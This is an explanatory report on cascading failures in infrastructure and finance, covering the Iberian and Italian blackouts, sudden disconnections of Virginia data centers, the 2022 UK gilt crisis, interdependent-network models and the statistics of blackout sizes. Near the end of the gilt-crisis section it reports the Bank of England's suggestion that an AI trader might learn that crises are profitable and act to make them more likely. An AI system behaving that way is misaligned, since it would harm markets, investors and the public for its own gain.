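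Red Eléctrica's second claim is weaker. It counts three separate losses of generation, which would exceed N-1. But if the first loss caused the others, the grid failed the N-1 rule, which requires it to survive a single loss and its consequences. The Granada disconnection was also small, at about 1.4% of Spanish demand. The four nuclear reactors running that day each supplied more than twice as much on average, and the rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any one of them. In Red Eléctrica's favor, the Granada disconnection was not the only disturbance in that minute, since renewable output also fell and small generators were lost.

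The grid most likely passed its N-1 check but was no longer N-1 secure when it needed to be. The check's result depended on assumptions, including that relays and power plants would behave as required. Assumptions like these can have a large effect. In the Nordic study of how rules on reactive power and fast automatic switching affect a future grid, a change in assumptions cut the share of insecure cases from 17.4% to 1.1%.

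### Restoring the power, and what stayed lost

Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start their own pumps and controls. After a total blackout, operators depend on the few that can start without it, often hydroelectric plants, in a procedure called a *black start*. Each of these plants supplies a small island of customers, and the operators enlarge the islands and join them. They have to keep generation and demand balanced as they add plants and customers, or the island collapses.

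Spain had help from France, through a line that was live again by 12:44, and from Morocco, through a link that was live by 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun their black starts by 13:30. Portugal did not get its first black-start plant going until 16:11 Spanish time, more than three and a half hours after the collapse. The Portuguese grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and the Spanish grid at 04:00.

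The blackout was therefore reversible for the grid, but not for everyone who depended on it. A woman in Portugal died after her home ventilator's battery ran out, and three members of a family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty generator. In all, the blackout may have caused at least eight deaths. Spain's main employers' organization put the economic loss at 1.6 billion euros. For someone relying on a ventilator battery, power had to return within hours, and restoring the national grid took longer.

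During the Iberian blackout, several villages in Greenland lost telecommunications for about six hours because their satellite link used a station on Gran Canaria. The island still had power, but the cable to the station ran through mainland Spain.

Portugal's government responded by keeping an existing black-start plant available until at least 2030 and planning two more. The panel's recommendations also cover testing black-start plants.

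### Data centers in Virginia

The relays in Spain disconnected generators, while similar automatic protection in Virginia disconnected customers. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, some 60 data centers disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains the disconnection in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

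A device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is sensible because many faults clear by themselves. The equipment was set to try three times at each end of the line. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

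A data center rides through a brief voltage dip on batteries and normally returns to the grid within moments. Many in Virginia were also set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

Both rules were reasonable, but together they turned one broken part into a sudden loss of demand as large as the output of a big power station. This was mainly a common-cause failure, because many data centers were exposed to the same voltage dips and had the same rule. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that produces reactive power. Nobody lost power, but grid operators had not expected the drop in demand, because they had always prepared for large losses of generation,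 not demand.

It happened again in February 2025, with a loss of similar size, and on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when a fault on another 230 kV line in the same region led to the loss of about 3,800 MW (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). This time the disconnections also cascaded. The first data centers to disconnect raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused more to disconnect about a minute later. According to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, the original fault came from a connection that overheated because its bolts were badly tightened.

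NERC has so far relied mostly on recommendations. It issued a set in September 2025 and found from the replies that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". These include collecting data centers' protection settings, adding them to models, testing new sites with the voltage 10% above and below normal, and installing recorders. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

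US energy regulators ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards by 31 December 2026. As of August, these were to cover connection requirements and data for models, and a requirement for a minimum ability to stay connected through voltage dips was to follow in 2027. The first standards should help to declare the dependency, and the 2027 requirement should weaken it. The July 2026 event shows that declaring the dependency is not enough, because everyone concerned had by then known about the problem for at least 18 months.

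### What AI agents could change

No AI agent controlled the equipment that failed in Spain or Virginia. AI did contribute to demand, since NERC counts AI training among the uses of these new loads. The EU's AI Act permits AI in safety-related parts of the electricity supply, but it classes such systems as high-risk and therefore requires human oversight.

Researchers have tested agents as grid operators mostly in simulation. The French operator RTE, for example, has run competitions in which AI agents reroute power to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated grid. Doing well in these competitions is evidence that an agent can manage overloads over minutes and hours, but little evidence of how it would handle a cascade of relays that is over in seconds.

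Many agents controlling power plants or batteries for separate owners might also destabilize the grid by acting together. Red Eléctrica notes that solar plants can already change their output within seconds when market prices move. Suppose agents managing 5,000 MW of such plants all respond to the same fall in price by switching them off. At the power factor that Albustami and Taha assumed, the grid would lose about 1,000 MVAr of absorption, ten times as much as in the reduction just before the blackout. The Iberian blackout is evidence that a fast drop in output can raise the voltage dangerously, but not that independent agents would act in unison. They might if they shared a model or a pricing signal, though the owners could limit how fast each plant may change its output.

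An agent advising the control room at 12:03 would have had half an hour to help. With only Red Eléctrica's information, it would probably have recommended the same agreed measures, because they were the documented response to oscillations. It could have done better with a tool like the one Albustami and Taha built, which estimates beforehand how an action will change the voltage at each relay. In their simulations, the tool flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time it covered. But it needs the relay settings, and without them it can only report that it has too little data to call a plant safe.

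## The British government bond crisis of 2022

During the Iberian blackout, each group of plants that disconnected to protect itself raised the voltage for the rest. British pension investments failed in a similar way in September 2022. Funds that had bought government bonds with borrowed money had to sell when prices fell, and their selling lowered the price of the bonds that other funds still held. Within days, the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, had to buy bonds itself. Financial regulators now worry that AI agents could sell together in the same way, though agents played no part in the 2022 crisis.

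### Why pension schemes used borrowed money

A UK government bond, or *gilt*, pays its owner set amounts on set dates. Its *yield* is the annual return for someone who buys it at today's price, so when yields rise, prices fall. The effect is largest for bonds that pay far in the future. A promise of £100 in 30 years is worth about £31 today at a yield of 4%, but only £21 at 5.3%.

Pensions are also promises of money decades from now, so their value today moves in the same way. A pension scheme that owns enough long-term gilts is protected, because its assets and its promises rise and fall together. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts. Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter to Parliament that more than 40% of UK schemes promising a set pension were in deficit in August 2021. To close the gap, schemes also wanted to own shares, which tend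 to earn more than gilts.

Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let schemes do both. The fund adds borrowed money to the scheme's capital and buys gilts with the total. Most of the borrowing is through *repo*, in which the fund sells a gilt to a bank and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. The gilt acts as security for what is in effect a loan. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses trading records to reconstruct the accounts of 238 such funds. At the start of September 2022, the funds held about £300 billion in assets, about half of it financed by borrowing.

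When gilt prices fall, the bank asks for more security. The fund then has to either get cash from its pension schemes or sell gilts to repay some of the loan.

### The arithmetic of a forced sale

Suppose a fund has £3 million of gilts, £2 million of debt and £1 million of capital, and its rules require it to keep its gilts at three times its capital. The table shows the fund's position, in millions of pounds, through two falls in gilt prices.

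| Step | Gilts | Debt | Capital | Gilts ÷ capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Prices fall 10% | 2.70 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| The fund sells 0.60 and repays debt | 2.10 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Prices fall another 10% | 1.89 | 1.40 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| The fund sells 0.42 and repays debt | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 3.0 |

After the first fall, the fund has to sell 22% of its remaining gilts. A fund that keeps a ratio of 3 must sell twice as much as it has just lost, and a fund that keeps a ratio of 5 must sell four times its loss.

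One fund's sale is too small to move the market. But if hundreds of funds hold the same gilts and follow similar rules, they all sell at once, and their sales can cause the second fall in the table. By then the fund has lost half its capital, although the outside event moved prices by only 10%.

Whether the selling dies out depends on how much other investors are willing to buy. If each round of sales lowers prices by half as much as the fall that caused it, the falls are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of a little under 20%. If each round lowers prices by as much as the one before, the selling stops only when the funds run out of capital or a new buyer arrives. A fund manager can calculate the fund's own sales exactly but can only guess how much others will be willing to buy that week.

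### The funds run out of time

On Friday 23 September 2022, the government announced the mini-budget, a package of expansionary measures. Yields on long-term gilts rose by 0.3 percentage points that day, and the 30-year yield rose by another 0.5 points on Monday. By Monday evening, LDI managers were telling the Bank they might soon have to sell gilts. Cunliffe writes that their reports, taken at face value, implied at least £50 billion of extra sales in a market that had recently traded £12 billion a day.

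Gilt prices recovered a little on Tuesday morning, but the 30-year yield then rose by 0.67 percentage points before evening. Several managers warned that their funds would probably owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next day. Their lenders would then have taken the gilts and probably sold them too. The 30-year yield had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023).

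The pension schemes had plenty of money. Higher yields had helped many of them, because their pension promises lost more value than their assets did. Pinter and colleagues estimate that the LDI funds' debts never exceeded 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes. But the lenders had a claim only on the funds, and a scheme's trustees typically had to approve any transfer to them.

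Raising cash was hardest for pooled funds, each of which managed money for many small schemes. In *Risks from leverage*, Breeden (2022), then the Bank's executive director for financial stability, says that these schemes typically had a week or two to send more cash. The LDI funds could recover with more cash, but getting it took days longer than the market allowed. A scheme could also hold back in the hope that the others would pay. Pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor. Life insurers had similar assets but kept their debts on their own balance sheets, and they came under much less stress.

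Hedge funds could have steadied prices by buying early, since they had profited from the rise in yields and very likely had money to spend. But 44% of what they bought in the two weeks after the mini-budget was bought on the morning of 28 September, just before the Bank announced that it would intervene. Pinter and colleagues suspect that the hedge funds were waiting for the lowest price and perhaps expected the Bank to act, but they call the evidence only indicative.

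### What the Bank bought

At 11 a.m. on 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts every weekday until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day. The Bank had considered lending instead, but the funds needed to reduce their debts, and a loan would have added to them.

The Bank set its prices low enough that only sellers in real difficulty would accept them. In the first six auctions, it bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion it was offered. The purchases also had a fixed end date, which gave the schemes a reason to send cash quickly.

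The trouble then spread to index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation. In a second letter, Cunliffe explains that dealers who buy these gilts often sell ordinary ones to reduce their risk, so a collapse in the index-linked market would have spread to the larger market for ordinary gilts. The Bank had never bought index-linked gilts, so it had to build a process for doing so. It started buying them on 11 October, a day after their 30-year yields had risen by about 0.6 percentage points.

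The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts in total, including £7.2 billion of index-linked gilts. Breeden reports that LDI funds raised over £40 billion and sold over £30 billion of gilts during the operation. Inflation was above 10% at the time, and buying bonds can raise it further. But Bandera and Stevens (2024), in *Stable gilts and stable prices*, find that the purchases calmed the market without materially changing the Bank's monetary policy.

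### How much of the fall came from forced selling?

The mini-budget would have lowered gilt prices even if no fund had been forced to sell. To separate its effect from that of forced selling, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that came due at similar times and traded within the same hour, but differed in how heavily LDI funds had held them before the crisis. News about government borrowing should affect two such gilts about equally, so a gap between their prices points to the funds' selling.

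Before the mini-budget, no price gap was opening between the heavily held gilts and the others. By 27 September, the heavily held gilts were almost 7% cheaper. The gap closed when the Bank of England stepped in, reopened to nearly 8% by 11 October, and was gone by the end of October. If the funds had sold because they knew something bad about those particular gilts, the gap should have lasted.

The method probably understates the effect, because forced sales can also lower the price of the gilts used for comparison. A cruder comparison, which ignores when the gilts came due, gives a gap of 16.7%, but that is probably too high because the funds held longer-term gilts, which lose more when yields rise. The researchers settle on about 10%, roughly half of the total fall in prices. The Bank had an interest in this result, since forced selling was its reason for intervening, but the gap's disappearance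 is hard to explain without forced selling.

### What supervisors had examined

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined a similar risk in 2018, when it assessed how well pension schemes could cope with a sudden rise in interest rates of up to one percentage point. The assessment covered the schemes that made most use of derivatives, contracts whose value here depended on interest rates. The committee also said that borrowing by LDI funds needed monitoring, and the Bank worked with the pensions regulator on a survey of schemes in 2019.

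Cunliffe writes that risk managers and the designers of other tests had also assumed that yields would move no more than one point in such a short time. This looked cautious, because the largest one-day rise in long-term yields since 2000 had been 0.29 points. The rise in September 2022 was 1.3 or 1.6 points, depending on which of the Bank's figures one uses.

The 2018 exercise also dealt only with calls for cash on derivatives, but repo made up about 72% of the LDI funds' debt in 2022. Cunliffe told MPs that the Bank had not stress-tested the LDI funds themselves, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*. The Bank did not regulate them, and most were based outside the UK.

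Testing a larger shock would have fixed only part of the problem. In such a test, the examiner picks a rise in yields and checks who can pay. If forced selling caused about half of the fall in prices, the outside shock may have raised yields by only 0.65 to 0.8 percentage points, which was within the limit. The funds' own sales would then have pushed the rise past that limit.

After the crisis, the funds reported that they had enough extra capital to withstand much larger rises in yields. Cunliffe cautioned that they would probably start selling bonds before they had used it up. The extra capital makes a fund less likely to fail, but the fund's sales could still disrupt the market.

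### A dependency with no contract behind it

The LDI funds harmed one another through their common holdings, because one fund's sale changed the value of what the others owned. A dependency map drawn from their contracts would have linked each fund to its pension schemes and lenders, but not to the other funds. In contagion through bank loans, by contrast, a borrower's failure to pay directly costs the lender money.

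The rise in yields was a common cause that hit every fund at once, and the selling that followed was a cascade that also affected investors outside the LDI funds. Pinter (2023) found in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* that their trading costs rose sharply and that the spread of prices in the market more than doubled within days. Breeden calculates that about £200 billion of pooled funds threatened a £1.4 trillion gilt market, which supported about £2 trillion of lending to the wider economy.

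Common holdings are hard to declare because nobody involved sees all of them. Breeden gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 and cost its banks about $10 billion. It had built up large positions through several banks, none of which knew the total. Even a complete list of holdings would not show how strongly the owners are connected, because that also depends on how much each has borrowed and who is ready to buy.

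### Prices recovered, but forced sellers did not

By the end of October 2022, the discount on heavily held gilts had disappeared. The Bank waited for the market to settle and then sold everything it had bought, over 12 trading days between 29 November 2022 and 12 January 2023.

Funds that had sold at low prices could not undo their losses in the same way. Suppose prices return to their starting level after the last row of the table. A fund that had never sold would have its £1 million of capital back. The fund in the table would have gilts worth £1.81 million and debts of £0.98 million, leaving £0.83 million, a permanent loss of 17% of its capital. It could buy back the gilts it had sold, but only at the higher price, and whoever bought them in the meantime would gain the difference.

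A scheme that sells gilts can also lose its protection. If yields then fall, its pension promises become more expensive again, but it has fewer gilts to offset the increase. Hall (2023), also speaking for the Bank, describes how such a scheme finds that its long-term hedge was really a temporary bet, "unwound at unattractive levels".

There is no official total for these losses. Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil* reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told MPs he had no figure, partly because of how pension schemes keep their accounts. The sales were legitimate trades at market prices, so there was no error for an exchange to cancel.

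### Could AI agents sell together?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how AI could produce a similar rush to sell. Trading firms might rely on the same few models or datasets, or independently develop very similar designs. Their AI systems would then buy the same assets and sell them at the same time, which would be most dangerous if the firms had borrowed to buy the assets. The Bank also suggests that an AI trader might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

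The evidence in 2025 was mostly about what people expected. When the International Monetary Fund asked market participants about the risks of generative AI, herding and market concentration were the top concerns. In a survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. High-speed trading firms and certain hedge funds told the Bank of England they were experimenting with autonomous strategies, but the more advanced models they used mostly followed set rules under human supervision. They also tended to build their models in-house, which makes a flaw in one shared model less likely to affect them all.

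Agents have since spread through finance, though the reported uses are mostly outside trading. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) mentions fraud detection and customer service. The watchdog is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators but cannot impose rules on them. In June, the FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in which it warned that shared models, data and providers could make firms behave alike and deepen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB published the final version, with 12 practices for financial firms, in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

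An LDI fund that sold gilts to reduce its debt was managing its own risk sensibly. The danger came from many funds selling at the same time, so good practice within each firm would not be enough to prevent a repeat of 2022. The Bank says more generally that firms can each manage their risks well and still destabilize the system.

Using different AI models would not be enough to prevent agents from selling together. The LDI funds did not need shared software to do so, because they had similar holdings, debts and limits. Agents built on ten different models could do the same if their owners gave them the same borrowing limits. Agents with no debts could keep their assets when prices fell, even if they all ran on one model, though they might still choose to sell.

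AI could also make markets steadier. The Bank argues that better use of data could help firms notice dangerous levels of borrowing earlier, so that fewer would be unprepared for a fall in prices. It also cites an FSB suggestion that AI could help investment managers tailor portfolios to individual clients, which would make the portfolios less alike. In 2022, the schemes had the money but could not move it in time, and an agent with the trustees' advance permission might have sent it the same day. But if agents sped up selling as well, prices could fall too fast for even a same-day transfer to be enough.

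These arguments are hard to settle without testing how trading agents behave in a crisis. The Bank is working with authorities abroad on ways to simulate agents that herd under stress, according to a letter from Breeden quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Such a simulation would need to include the agents' debts and holdings as well as their models, because the LDI funds were forced to sell by their debts and holdings.

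## How often and how far failures spread: models against records

The failures covered so far are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often an ordinary failure spreads or how far it usually gets. Some researchers study this with mathematical models, in which they can start thousands of failures and count what stops working, while others collect records of real failures. The best-known model ends in sudden, total collapse, but most recorded cascades stopped quickly.

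### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a power network and a communication network. The power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity from the stations.

In the model, each network is a set of nodes joined by random links. Every node in network A has a partner in network B, and neither works without the other. A node also has to belong to its own network's *core*, the largest group of working nodes that links still connect. A failure then spreads in alternating rounds:

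1. Some randomly chosen nodes in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Other nodes in A have now lost their connection to A's core. They fail too, along with their partners.
3. B has different links, so these losses cut off a different set of nodes from B's core. Those nodes and their partners in A fail.
4. The rounds continue until neither network loses any more nodes or nothing is left.

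Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. If a random share *y* of A's nodes remains, P_A(*y*) is the fraction of those nodes that belong to A's core. P_B(*x*) is the same for B. The cascade stops when

x = p · P_A(y) and y = p · P_B(x).

Here *x* is the share of B's nodes that remain after the initial failure and the losses passed on from A, and *y* is the equivalent for A. The two networks have unrelated links, so losses in one act as further random damage to the other. Total collapse, with *x* and *y* both zero, always satisfies the equations. If the initial damage is small enough, there is another solution in which the cascade stops earlier.

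The equations are simpler when both networks are random and have the same average number of links per node, *k*. Let *w* be the share of all nodes still working at the end. A node has on average *kw* links to the core, and the chance that it has none is e^(−kw). For a single network, this gives w = p(1 − e^(−kw)). With two dependent networks, a node and its partner must both be linked to their cores, so w = p(1 − e^(−kw))². The table gives the results for an average of four links.

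| Nodes lost at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network's core shrinks smoothly and disappears only when 75% of the nodes are gone. The dependent networks collapse when the initial loss reaches 38.6%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, which is the smallest core that can sustain itself.

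Suppose a planner knows everything about network A except its dependence on network B. If A initially loses 50% of its nodes, the planner correctly calculates that A's core would contain 40% of the original nodes. But B cannot keep all of those nodes connected, and its core contains only 25%. The next round of failures leaves 13% in A's core. B's remaining nodes would then average fewer than one link each, which is too few to form a core, and both networks would fail.

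The planner would not have caught the mistake in a test with less damage. At a 30% loss, the forecast is only nine percentage points too high, which the planner might attribute to imperfect data. At a 39% loss, the same mistake produces a forecast of 54% when the actual figure is zero.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, in their model, interdependent networks with a more uneven spread of links collapsed after less damage than networks with the same average number of links spread more evenly. The reverse is true of a single network, where having a few very well-connected nodes tends to help it survive random failures, because most failures hit less important nodes. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in A may have a partner in B with only one or two links, and the hub then fails as easily as its partner does.

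In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) describe how a collapse close to the threshold can begin with a plateau, in which each round removes very little, before it accelerates. They suggest that a small intervention during the plateau could stop the cascade, but someone would have to recognize the danger while the losses still looked minor.

### Partial dependence and distance

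Real networks rarely depend on each other completely. A server with an emergency generator, for example, can keep running when the local power station fails. Parshani and colleagues extended the model in 2010 to include such independent nodes, and Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) describe the results in a review. The collapse was still abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on a partner, but when only 10% did, the core shrank gradually, much as it does in a single network. Removing enough dependencies can therefore make a collapse gradual, as well as change how much damage the system can take.

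How far failures spread also depends on the distance between dependent nodes. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, consider two networks laid out as square grids. If every node depends on the node in the same position in the other grid, both networks lose the same nodes and no feedback occurs. If each node depends on one a short distance from that position, failures spread only locally.

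At longer distances, a hole in one place can grow outward until it destroys both networks, provided it exceeds a critical size. That size doesn't depend on how large the networks are, so under these conditions a company could double the size of its system without making it any safer from a local mistake.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could prove the theory on real infrastructure, because researchers can't run controlled experiments on it. They instead tested the theory on two layers of superconducting material, which carries current without resistance when cold enough. The material between the layers blocked electricity but let heat through, so a hot spot in one layer could warm the other. Each layer alone lost its superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose, but the coupled layers lost it abruptly and together. The experiment is good evidence that a physical system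 can behave like the model when it is built to fit the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show whether power and communication networks fit them.

### Did communication failures spread Italy's 2003 blackout?

Supporters of the model often cite the blackout that hit almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues write that researchers understood it as a result of the coupling between power and communication networks. They illustrate this with a simulation rather than a reconstruction of what happened that night. The simulation runs the model on maps of the two Italian networks, with each server assigned to the nearest power station. The cascade starts at one power station and shuts down servers, which then disables more stations.

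The official inquiry by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes a different sequence. According to its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the sequence began at 3:01 a.m., when electricity jumped from a Swiss transmission line to a tree. The line disconnected, and a neighboring line took on much of its load, bringing it to about 110% of its rated capacity. It could safely carry that much for roughly 15 minutes.

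The operators did not know about this time limit. At 3:11, the Swiss control center phoned its counterpart in Rome and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. Italy had done so by 3:21, but this was not enough. At 3:25, the second line also short-circuited through a tree, probably because the heat had made the line sag. The other lines into Italy then overloaded, and 12 seconds later the country was cut off from the European grid.

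Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity and was suddenly short of more than 6,600 MW. Automatic equipment disconnected customers and pumps, but power plants were disconnecting too, partly because of the low voltage and frequency. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) also attributes the collapse to the loss of imports and to load shedding that could not restore the balance between supply and demand.

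Communication failures appear in the inquiry only during the recovery. At 6:31, three hours into the blackout, the national control center lost its data from the Florence area and northern Rome. It later lost data from Naples and Palermo. UCTE judged that the first loss had little effect on how long the recovery took, but the later ones made it harder to coordinate work in the south. Crews sometimes had to travel to substations and operate the equipment by hand.

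The inquiry therefore supports only the weaker claim that communication problems made the recovery harder, not the claim that failing computers shut down more and more power stations. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues make the same distinction between longer blackouts and more widespread ones in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). Valdez and colleagues still repeated the feedback account in 2020, 16 years after the inquiry.

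Nobody on the phone call before the blackout knew how long the line could carry its load. This missing information was much simpler than a hidden link between two national networks. The two control centers also had an informal practice of switching off Italian pumps in an emergency. UCTE considered this the right response. The pumps were using about 3,500 MW, more than ten times the reduction the Swiss asked for.

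### Why a map of connections predicts blackouts poorly

The two-network model treats a power station as working if it is linked to the core. This is closer to how messages travel than to how electricity does. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts to every parallel path at once, in proportions that depend on the lines' electrical properties. The next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away, with many working lines in between.

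Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, removed up to ten nodes at a time from each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared measures of the damage. One measure, connectivity loss, used only the map of connections to calculate the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach. Another was the size of the blackout in a simulation that recalculated power flows after each failure and disconnected overloaded lines.

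The measures followed similar trends when averaged over many simulations. But for individual disturbances, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.48 overall and 0.21 for random failures, where connectivity loss accounts for about 4% of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% still caused very large blackouts.

Hines and colleagues found that connectivity loss roughly predicted the smallest blackout a disturbance could cause, but setting an upper limit on the damage requires an estimate of the largest.

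Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. Removing the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, but removing those that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts in the simulation. Random failure is therefore a poor model of an AI agent's mistakes, because a company is likely to give an agent work on its busiest systems, where an error can do more harm than the average random failure.

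The blackout simulation uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout of 2025. Korkali and colleagues list several other ways a blackout can spread, including stalled motors and operators who misread the situation, and note that no single model captures them all. Valdez and colleagues likewise say that physicists' models show possible mechanisms but do not precisely predict how a particular system will behave.

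### When more interdependence reduces the risk

Engineers usually connect a power grid to a communication network so that operators can see problems and respond. Buldyrev and colleagues leave out this benefit and assume that a dependency only transmits failure. Korkali and colleagues included it in a simulation of the 2,383-node Polish grid. They paired the grid with a communication network of the same size and a similar layout, and varied the share of power nodes connected to that network. A control center collected data once a minute and reduced supply or demand wherever this would relieve overloaded lines.

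They compared three versions of the dependency, each time disabling 5% of the power nodes at random:

- In the *vulnerable* version, a power failure disabled the local communication node, and a communication failure immediately shut down the local generators and customers.
- In the *ideal* version, communication nodes had perfect backup power and never failed.
- In the *intermediate* version, a communication node was more likely to fail the more power its location had lost, as it might with limited batteries. The local power equipment kept running without central control.

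More connections made the grid less robust in the vulnerable version and more robust in the other two. Korkali and colleagues also ran a version of the two-network model on these networks, and in it more connections always reduced robustness. They consider the vulnerable version extreme, because real control networks almost always have batteries and a substation does not shut down just because it loses contact.

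This is a strong objection to using the two-network model for power grids, but a weaker one for software, where a program may stop as soon as a service it needs is unavailable. During Amazon's 2025 outage, EC2's slowly expiring leases delayed the effects somewhat as a battery would, but Redshift logins through IAM had no such delay.

The control center in the simulation also never acts on a mistaken instruction. Communication links carry harmful instructions, such as those that raised the voltage in Spain, as efficiently as correct ones. The benefit Korkali and colleagues found therefore depends on how well the controller performs, and an AI agent in that position could raise or lower the risk.

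### What news reports recorded

Records avoid many of the models' assumptions, but they include only failures that someone noticed and wrote down. A group of mostly Dutch researchers used a database of serious infrastructure disruptions around the world, compiled from news reports. The database held more than 2,375 incidents when Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues published *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009). *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), which used data up to June 2009, put the total at more than 4,500.

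In the 2009 study, a few sectors caused most of the cascades in Europe. The news reports hardly ever described a failure that spread through mutual dependence, in which two infrastructures each need the other. The two-network model relies on this feedback.

The group's later paper, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), reports that cascades between infrastructures were not rare, but most stopped quickly. They followed a few paths around energy and telecommunications, mostly in one direction. The researchers found no sign of many unknown dependencies and concluded that the evidence weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight.

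The 2004 telecommunications failure in Rome fits this pattern, because the disruption it caused elsewhere does not seem to have made things worse at the flooded exchange.

News reports are a biased sample. Journalists are more likely to cover a failure that affects several services, which makes cascades look more common than they are. But they are also likely to miss cascades whose links the organizations involved haven't found or don't want to discuss. When 60 data centers in Virginia disconnected in July 2024, nobody lost power, so the public had little reason to notice.

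The database tracks how failures spread from one infrastructure to another, so a cascade within one infrastructure, such as the successive disconnections of power plants in Spain, could appear as a single energy failure with a few effects on other sectors. The finding that most cascades stop quickly is therefore weak evidence of how far a failure can travel inside one power grid or cloud provider. The data also end before companies moved much of their computing to a few cloud providers, which may have created new paths for failures to spread.

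The finding about unknown dependencies deserves the most caution. These records include a dependency only after it has caused a failure and someone has traced the cause. Redshift's worldwide dependence on a login service in Virginia would not have appeared in them before October 2025. The records are good evidence that most reported cascades followed familiar paths, but they cannot rule out that the next one will follow an unfamiliar path.

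### The heavy tail of blackout sizes

Even if most failures stop early, the few that don't may cause much of the total damage. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues studied the sizes of blackouts in several countries and argue in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007) that the frequency of large blackouts roughly follows a power law. In a power law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by another fixed factor. Very large events are then much more common than under a more familiar distribution, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

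An invented record shows the difference. Suppose a country had 100 blackouts of at least 100 MW in a decade, and ten of these were at least 1,000 MW. Two curves can fit both numbers:

| Size of blackout | Power law | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 MW | 100 per decade | 100 per decade |
| At least 1,000 MW | 10 per decade | 10 per decade |
| At least 10,000 MW | 1 per decade | 1 in 10 billion years |

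Under the power law, a blackout ten times as large is a tenth as frequent, while under the exponential curve, every additional 900 MW divides the frequency by ten. A planner with only these two numbers could not tell which curve was right, but a national blackout is a serious possibility under the power law and practically impossible under the exponential curve.

The average is also unreliable under a power law like this one. Blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those between 100 and 1,000 MW, but each is about ten times as large, so both groups contribute about equally to the total. A decade without a very large blackout would make the average much lower even if the grid were no safer.

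Large blackouts can have ordinary causes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a common pattern in several major blackouts, including Italy's in 2003. A trivial event, such as a line touching a tree, combined with other problems, such as out-of-service equipment.

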